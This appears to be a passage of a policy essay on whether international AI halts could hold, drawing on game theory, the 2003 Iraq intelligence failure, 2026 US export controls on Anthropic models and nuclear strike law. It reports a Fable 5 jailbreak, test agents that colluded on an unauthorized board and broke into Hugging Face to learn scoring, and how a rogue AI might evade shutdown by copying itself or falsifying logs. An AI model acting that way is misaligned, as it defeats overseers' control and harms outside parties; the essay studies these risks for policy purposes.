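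Martin and Kelly's conclusion can pass this test if winning is dangerous for the winner. Suppose that a state that trains alone has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and that this outcome is worth −15. Training alone is then worth $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 15 = 3$, no more than mutual restraint. If the chance is any higher, training alone is worth less than mutual restraint, even for a state that is certain to win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They therefore see a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to cooperate if it can trust the other to do the same.

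In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Assume that the payoffs of 1 when both sides race and 0 for restraint alone already include the danger of losing control. If the chance of losing control is 15%, training alone is worth 2, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. The game between A and B then becomes a stag hunt, in which A prefers to restrain itself if B does, but to race if B races. If $q$ is the probability that B restrains itself, A expects $3q$ from restraint and $2q + (1-q)$ from training, so it should restrain itself if $q$ is at least 0.5. Wagman (2026) argues more generally in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

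If two states think the danger is small, both may prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause. A comment under the online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calls this a "deadlock", which can arise when the believed chance of catastrophe is very low and the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing. Better verification cannot help in that case, because neither state wants the halt.

The state that is behind may also object. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. If a halt froze B's disadvantage and gave it only 2 in each period, B would need a weight of $(5-2)/(5-1) = 0.75$. If a threat, such as sabotage, reduced B's payoff from racing to −1, the required weight would fall back to 0.5. Letting B catch up partway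 before the halt would raise its payoff from restraint, but A might refuse to give up its lead.

The audits that Martin and Kelly propose would help only if they were frequent. If each period lasts three months, a state that started training just after an annual audit might go unnoticed for four periods. The halt would then hold only with a weight of at least 0.84, and no weight would be enough if the cheater had a 16% chance of winning in each period.

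### Which quantities are unknown?

Nobody has measured any of the numbers that decide whether an AI halt would hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on how their payoffs rank the outcomes. That ranking is enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but a threshold such as 0.5 depends on the payoffs' exact values. Each government knows its own preferences best and has reasons to misstate them. Government A might claim to be content with a race to get better terms. The weight $d$ could also change with an election, or fall suddenly if a government came to believe that superintelligence was only months away.

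The delay $k$ and the false alarm rate $f$ depend partly on tools that engineers are still testing. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which runs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and checks declared work by recomputing it. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification tools and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies develop such tools and have an interest in their success. Their tests could provide early estimates of $k$ and $f$ for equipment that a state has declared, but not for hidden data centers.

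The chance of permanent dominance, $w$, is the hardest to estimate. It depends on how fast AI could improve itself, whether its owner could turn that into military power, and how quickly the other side could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would completely dominate the losers, while many advocates of racing assume it would. Governments could measure $k$ and $f$ better through joint tests before signing, as Daley recommends, but they would have to rely on forecasts for $w$ because the only direct test would be to build the system the halt forbids.

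## How did governments misjudge Iraq's weapons in 2003?

American and British intelligence agencies began with a reasonable suspicion that Iraq had kept forbidden weapons and gradually came to treat it as fact. They took ambiguous evidence as confirmation and missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The two governments then judged for themselves that Iraq had broken its obligations, and invaded in March 2003. Iraq did not have the weapons. Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by Sir John Chilcot, found that neither British intelligence assessors nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that it had none.

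After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles with a range of more than 150 km, under international inspection. The inspectors left in 1998, after Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had blocked their work. In September 2002, during the debate about war, several US senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies, which had about three weeks to produce it. The agencies had never produced one devoted to Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, part of a 2004 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

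### What the agencies concluded

The table compares the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. The findings come from the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

| Weapons | Estimate of October 2002 | Confidence | Found after the invasion |
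|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories | High that it had weapons | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | High that it had weapons | No substantial stocks or credible signs of new production |
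| Missiles | Some exceeded the permitted range | High | Correct |

The estimate contained dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Iraq's new drone was mainly for reconnaissance rather than for spreading chemical or biological agents. The agencies also admitted they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs.

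The public version of the intelligence estimate was firmer than the secret one. The secret text began with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs. The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began with "Iraq has continued" and left out the admission about missing information. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the omissions line by line.

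The agencies were closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions. In a passage the Iraq Inquiry quotes, the Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. RFE/RL reported that the group's leader, Charles Duelfer, could not rule out a slim possibility that some old weapons remained hidden.

### The opposite mistake before 1991

In November 1990 American agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent. Iraq admitted in 1995 to making about 30,000 liters, after inspectors confronted it with evidence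 of its imports and after Saddam's son-in-law defected.

These surprises changed how analysts interpreted a lack of evidence. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce material for a bomb, but could not tell whether it had started. Once the inspectors left, analysts assumed that Iraq would take advantage of their absence, although as late as December 2000 they had seen no major step toward a bomb. According to the WMD Commission, analysts worried during 2002 about another surprise like the one in 1991.

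The worry about missing a breach was legitimate, but it should have influenced the decision about what to do, not the estimate of what Iraq had. In the earlier example, state A acts at any probability above 10% because it considers a missed breach nine times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold already accounts for the fear of missing a breach. If A's analysts believe the probability of a breach is 8% but report 20% to be safe, they count that fear a second time, and A acts when, by its own weighing of the two errors, it should have waited.

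### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a strong aluminum alloy. The CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to produce material for a bomb. Experts at the Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets.

The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those of the Nasser 81, a rocket Iraq had told inspectors about in 1996. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center nevertheless called a rocket use "highly unlikely", and its opinion made the CIA more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the Nasser's dimensions, though the Energy Department had published them a year earlier. Iraq had probably copied the Nasser from an Italian rocket, so a CIA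 officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency declined in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges, but not well. It would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for at least 100,000. No country seeking its first bomb had ever run so many. The estimate also treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version.

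The main military intelligence agencies sided with the CIA, while the State Department and the IAEA sided with the Energy Department. But the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because of reports, later found to rest on forged documents, that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Nearly every agency therefore supported the main conclusion, even though they disagreed about the main evidence for it. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003, he mentioned the dispute over the tubes but sided with the CIA.

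The Survey Group later found that the rocket program best explained the tubes. It had some trouble explaining why Iraq wanted such precise tubes when its rocket makers were also accepting cruder ones. Engineers under a demanding boss seem to have tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate. Analysts abroad could have checked the tubes' dimensions, though they could hardly have guessed why the specifications were so tight.

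### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had mobile biological factories came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in vehicles to evade inspectors. The Germans shared their notes with the Pentagon's human intelligence service but would not let Americans question him. The service, which considered itself only a "conduit", circulated almost 100 reports of his claims from January 2000 to September 2001 without trying to check whether he was reliable.

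Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to support Curveball. Intelligence officers had already judged one of the three to be a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, and it was used in the estimate. Another took back his story after the invasion. Satellite images showed a wall across a path that Curveball said the vehicles used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall as a deception.

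In the autumn of 2002, a German representative warned a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that Germany would officially deny this. That December, a CIA operations officer argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and she prevailed. A memorandum written the next day cited in his support that American contractors had built the equipment he described and that it worked, although this showed only that such a factory was possible and not that Iraq had one.

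Powell had spent days trying to remove weak material from his speech, but he never heard these doubts and described the mobile factories to the Security Council. One officer recalled warning the CIA's director, George Tenet, by telephone shortly before the speech. In the officer's account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet did not recall any such warning.

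In January 2004, travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq when he claimed to have been at a biological weapons site. The CIA withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion. An analyst who had argued in late 2003 that Curveball was unreliable told the commission that his office director accused him of "making waves" and that he was later asked to leave the unit.

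### What did the inspectors find?

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 14 February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council that his team had found no weapons of mass destruction. Blix said that some items Iraq had not accounted for might not exist, but that Iraq needed to provide evidence. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no sign of continuing nuclear weapons work. The IAEA recognized the Niger documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. One dated a meeting Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that day was a Friday.

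On 20 February Blix told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" to invade with 250,000 troops and find very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear.

The inspections did not change the decision partly because the two governments had made them a test of Iraq's cooperation rather than a search for weapons. Blair said publicly in January that failing to cooperate fully would be enough to justify military action. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its old stock, which made the destruction hard to prove. When Iraq declared in December that it had no banned weapons, British assessors compared the declaration with their own mistaken judgments and took the difference as deceit.

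The military timetable also left little time for inspections. By the end of January, Blair and President George W. Bush were discussing a campaign that could start around 10 March, while France, Germany and Russia wanted inspections to continue. On 7 March Blix reported that Iraq was no longer preventing the inspectors from doing their job. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that this should certainly have prompted a review of the British intelligence, but none took place. It also concluded that the governments had not exhausted diplomacy and that the war was not a last resort.

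### Who was to decide that Iraq was in breach?

In 1990, Security Council Resolution 678 authorized force against Iraq to free Kuwait. Britain argued that a serious enough breach of the 1991 ceasefire terms could revive that authority. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. False statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a "further material breach" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, 2016). The Council would meet to consider any reported breach, but the resolution did not state whether the Council had to find the breach itself or authorize force again.

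The resolution left this gap deliberately. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, Foreign Secretary Jack Straw told the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, that France and Russia had agreed to leave the matter open. Straw read the resolution as requiring Iraq to comply "or else". Goldsmith replied that the question was who would decide the "or else", and at first thought that only the Council could. The resolution thus left its most important point, who would decide, open to auto-interpretation.

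Goldsmith's view changed as war approached:

- On 14 January 2003 his draft advice was that Resolution 1441 would not by itself authorize force.
- On 27 February, after speaking to British diplomats and American lawyers who had followed the negotiations, he told Blair's officials that there was a "reasonable case" for relying on it.
- On 7 March he advised that a second resolution was the safest course and that a court might well reject the British argument. Britain would need hard evidence that Iraq had failed to comply, and the inspectors' views would be highly significant.
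- On 13 March, after the armed forces and civil service asked for a clear answer, he concluded that the better view was that force would be lawful.

The next day Goldsmith's office asked Blair to confirm that, in his view, Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's private secretary replied on 15 March that this was Blair's "unequivocal view". The reply cited no evidence and did not mention the inspectors. It also misquoted the resolution's requirement that Iraq cooperate in its implementation, writing "interpretation" instead.

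The legal test had required hard evidence, but it now rested on one leader's stated belief. The Iraq Inquiry could not establish the grounds for that belief and thought senior ministers should have examined the question with formal advice. The Cabinet did not see the letters before it approved the invasion. The Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, but it found that Britain had undermined the Security Council's authority by claiming to uphold it without majority support in the Council.

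### Did political pressure shape the intelligence?

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments about Iraq's weapons, and all the analysts it questioned denied changing a judgment for that reason. But the commission was not authorized to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, a limit quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that this limit made it impossible to tell whether leaders should push the agencies harder, as the commission recommended, or whether too much pushing had caused the failure.

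Some of the commission's own evidence suggests that analysts were influenced in subtler ways. An Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program. A senior intelligence officer described a growing belief among analysts that war was inevitable. Others said their managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus.

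Pressure for war cannot explain the whole error, however. American agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's biological program in 2000, before Bush took office, and other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Politics had a clearer effect on what leaders told the public. In his foreword to a September 2002 government dossier, Blair claimed that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, but the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text. In 2008 the Senate committee found that American officials' statements about Iraq's nuclear program had generally matched the intelligence but left out the disagreements.

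### Could better analysis have found the truth?

The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or unsupported, and blamed groupthink. The WMD Commission accepted that the initial suspicion was reasonable but thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know. In Britain, a 2004 review led by Lord Butler found that Blair's government had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was warranted. Butler also criticized how informally the government made policy on Iraq.

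In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better methods would have helped less than the American inquiries suggested. He found the agencies' inferences plausible given Saddam's record, and thought the inquiries judged the process too harshly because their members knew the outcome. Good analysts would have expressed less confidence, but they would probably still have thought that Iraq had weapons. The truth also seemed unlikely at the time. Saddam had given up the weapons but would not dispel the suspicion that he still had them, partly because he did not want Iran to think Iraq was weak.

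Jervis is probably right about the overall conclusion, but the commission makes a strong case about the tubes and Curveball. Analysts could have found the rocket's dimensions, and they had enough warnings to distrust Curveball. Without those two pieces of evidence, the estimate would have looked more like the one of December 2000, in which analysts were suspicious but reported no firm sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear program. Such an estimate would have been a weaker argument for stopping inspections and starting a war, though it would not have cleared Iraq.

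### Which safeguards would help with AI?

The WMD Commission wanted agencies to check their sources, withdraw reports that came from fabricators, and protect dissent. The Iraq Inquiry wanted governments to separate the people who assess intelligence from those who argue for a policy, and to reconsider assumptions regularly. Most of this advice would also apply to a government, A, that suspects a rival, B, of training a forbidden AI model.

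A's analysts should count independent sources rather than reports, so a hundred messages from one informant in B's laboratory would count as one source. They should also ask how well a data center suits each possible purpose. Almost any large cluster could train a forbidden model, just as Iraq's aluminum tubes could have been used in centrifuges, so that capability alone is weak evidence of a violation. If B would deny the charge whether it was guilty or innocent, its denial is not evidence either way.

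Before an inspection, the analysts should write down which findings would lower their suspicion. Otherwise they may take an empty data center as proof that B has moved the work elsewhere. A separate team with access to the same evidence should argue that B has complied. A's leader should have to state the grounds for any conclusion that B is in breach and answer the inspectors' findings, which Blair's office did not do in March 2003.

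These rules would make A more honest in its estimate, but they would not determine how A acts on it. A government that greatly feared missing a breach could follow every rule, conclude that B was probably innocent, and still act.

### Where does the comparison fail?

A would have less time than the United States had in 2003. American analysts thought Iraq needed years to make material for a bomb, so a few more months of inspections carried little nuclear risk. B could finish a forbidden training run in days or weeks, so A could safely wait for inspectors only if B paused the suspected work in the meantime.

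B would also be more dangerous to attack. Iraq was weakened and could not strike back at the United States on a comparable scale, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a war. A leading AI power such as China or the United States has nuclear weapons, so a false alarm that led A to use force could do far more harm than the one in 2003.

The evidence would also differ from that on Iraq, where analysts had very little information and filled the gaps with assumptions. A would probably know a good deal about B's chips, power stations and published research. But B would be training permitted models all the time, and A would have to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

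Perhaps the biggest difference is that A might never discover its mistake. The Iraq Survey Group could question scientists and read captured documents because American troops occupied Iraq. A could not occupy B, and even a search of every data center there could not rule out that B had kept a copy of a forbidden model.

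## How do governments judge AI dangers today?

Governments judge AI dangers mostly in private, using unpublished criteria, and they depend on AI companies for much of the evidence. The fullest example is the US decision in June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. That decision should have been easier than judging a foreign rival's project, because US officials could test the models and question the people who built them.

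### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It lets one official, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, determine whether an AI model is a "covered frontier model". The director decides after consulting other officials, based on classified tests of the model's advanced cyber capabilities.

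The finding does not require anyone to act. A developer may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this arrangement does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it creates no right to sue over how officials apply it.

The test also covers only models that are unusually good at cyberattacks, so it could miss a model that met A and B's trigger by doing AI research without human help.

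### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners working on cyber defense. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to get around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the Commerce Department acted within about a day, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

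On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using either model without a license. The ban also applied inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

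On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

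The Commerce Department therefore determined the danger, chose the response and decided when the response would end. Anthropic's only role was to comply. The order restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones, so it was much milder than a halt.

### Was it a false alarm?

David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could help produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky.

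Anthropic later tested its claim on the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Every other model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

The company also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Outsiders have trouble checking this because, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order.

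One visible effect of the controls was that Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. An official could call that a success, although the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It is hard to see why a flaw shared by many public models required withdrawing only two.

It is also unclear who assessed the danger. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)), which has about 30 staff by Rasser's count. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

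### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

BIS can privately inform a company by letter that it now needs a license for a particular export. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. BIS had used them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

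Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. One regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered nearly every foreigner in the world. Commerce also cited a law on interim controls for emerging technology.

It is doubtful that Anthropic had exported anything. A user in Paris sends a question to a server and receives an answer, while the model stays where it is. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can imitate a model by training its own on a huge number of the model's answers, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. But when a foreigner in the United States is given a finished program, BIS does not treat that as an export of the program's source code, even though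 an expert could laboriously reconstruct some of the code.

Rozenshtein is more willing to accept the department's authority. An answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. That would support blocking dangerous answers. But a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the point in dispute.

An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that no law gave the department this power. The government lifted the controls a week later, after 18 days in which no independent body had checked the finding. A court might eventually decide whether the department can impose such controls again.

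### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI did not need a letter to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the recipients. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

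OpenAI had agreed to the limit, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary route. A duty isn't voluntary in any useful sense if a company that declines it risks losing its main product, and the Center, a liberal think tank, reasonably calls the result licensing in practice.

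In August officials showed the finished framework to selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but refused to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). People briefed on it told the news site Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition and that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued four agencies for details, including the legal authority for the reviews, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. In early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release the details.

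### What would Congress change?

In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. None of these proposals has become law.

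| Measure | Who decides | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June | NSA director | Classified cyber benchmark | Voluntary access before release |
| Export controls of June | Commerce Department | None published | No foreign use without a license |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator | Danger, but no binding federal safety standards | Government may block a model |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator | Review of each advanced model | No release without approval |
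| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Danger, and how fast capabilities grow | Government may block a model or limit growth |
| Superintelligence ban | Congress lists the traits, and officials and courts apply them | Superintelligence or a "precursor" trait | Prohibition and a pause in advanced development |

The SAFE AI Act and the ban come closest to a national halt condition because they could restrict development as well as release. The draft act relies on continuing judgment by evaluators who can see inside the companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The ban would leave officials less discretion because the law would list the traits. But Reason magazine argued in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. If so, its trigger would be met on the day the law took effect, whereas A and B set their triggers too late.

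Other bills concern emergencies. Rep. Lieu's office describes a proposal under which companies would report incidents to a federal department within seven days, and the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Lawmakers have also proposed kill switches, but Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

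### Chinese controls

China already reviews AI systems before release to control the content they generate. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, thinks China could easily adapt that process to check for safety. By July, China was also moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and limited to approved users. This would be a large change, because Chinese companies usually let anyone download their models. MacCarthy attributes the move to fear that the United States could use the models to attack Chinese networks, much as American officials feared Chinese use of Fable 5.

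The Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would let the United States monitor them. This shows that the government is willing to act on its own finding about a foreign product, but not that it has a test for dangerous capabilities or that an official could order a company to stop training when a model met it.

### Who discovered what happened at Hugging Face?

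In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

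An investigator needs the agents' messages and written reasoning to learn any of this, and satellites cannot observe them. The company holds these records, so the investigator can study only what it has kept and agrees to share. Even an honest government may therefore have to tell treaty partners that it knows only what a company and its chosen evaluator have reported. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked the administration for an independent investigation.

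OpenAI has since rebuilt its response system, which uses AI to monitor its agents. Its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Software would then make the first determination and act on it before any official heard of the problem. This makes sense for a single test, where a false alarm does little harm because the company can restart the test.

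### Could the United States carry out a shutdown?

Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours. A shutdown would be much harder if the company refused or had lost control of its system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity fast enough.

They treat cutting the power as the last of six steps. The first five are detecting the problem, revoking the AI's network access and passwords, shutting down the model, closing the data center, and forcing internet companies to disconnect it. Each step can fail. For instance, the AI may have accounts nobody knows about, or copies running on computers the developer doesn't control. People may also fail to agree in time that the system is out of control, and a capable AI could encourage that disagreement by falsifying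 its logs.

If companies won't act, the realistic way to cut an AI's power is a court order. But Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that electricity law was not written for urgent disconnections, so the process could give the AI time to copy itself elsewhere. Even cutting the grid connection may not stop the AI, since in two recent events backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

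Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI at a known site. In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and an AI that moves faster than anyone can issue an order would escape whether or not they did. Stopping a training run should be easier than stopping a finished model, which needs far less computing power and can therefore run at many smaller, less visible sites. But a treaty requiring A to stop a run within 24 hours would be of little use if A's courts needed weeks, and B could not easily tell whether A was cheating or waiting for a judge. Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

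### Should a national government be the judge?

The June case supports the argument about speed. The department acted three days after Fable 5's release, while trade law's dispute procedures take years. A government can also use classified tests and see models before their release, which companies might not allow a foreign inspector to do. It is also accountable to people at home. Kessler had to answer questions from Congress, where members of both parties criticized the bureau's methods.

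But that accountability was weak in practice. Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that developers can lose their main products under criteria the public has never seen. Congress needs to know those criteria to ask whether officials followed them.

Motive is harder to judge. Rasser calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic, which would give Amazon a reason to exaggerate. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so a shutdown could cost Amazon money. More troubling, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber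 abilities. None of this proves retaliation, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken the same step. But without a written finding, the government cannot easily show that it acted for the right reason.

Rasser proposes an agency that would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and could then order a temporary remedy. It would have to publish unclassified findings and issue a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the result. Three days is too short to evaluate a new model from scratch, but Rasser argues it is enough to check one specific claim about a model the agency has already tested. The remedy could be milder than withdrawal. For example, a narrow jailbreak could be handled with a repair and extra monitoring.

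Such findings would also help B. If A announced that none of its models had met the trigger for a halt, B would want to know which test A had used and how close the models came. At present the United States could not answer without revealing a classified benchmark. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear whether the secret framework even lets companies share their models with other governments.

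## What have strikes on nuclear programs achieved?

Strikes on nuclear programs have destroyed buildings and machines, and some have probably delayed a bomb. They have done less to stop governments from wanting one, and the attacks on Iran also left inspectors not knowing where its most dangerous material is. In every case the attackers acted on their own judgment of the danger, which was sometimes right.

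### When may a state strike first?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". According to Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three views of that right. Under the strictest, a state may use force only after an attack has occurred. The second also allows a pre-emptive strike against an imminent attack. The broadest allows a preventive strike against a threat that may materialize later, but most international lawyers reject that view.

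The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. It requires the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation". A strike on a reactor under construction could hardly meet that test.

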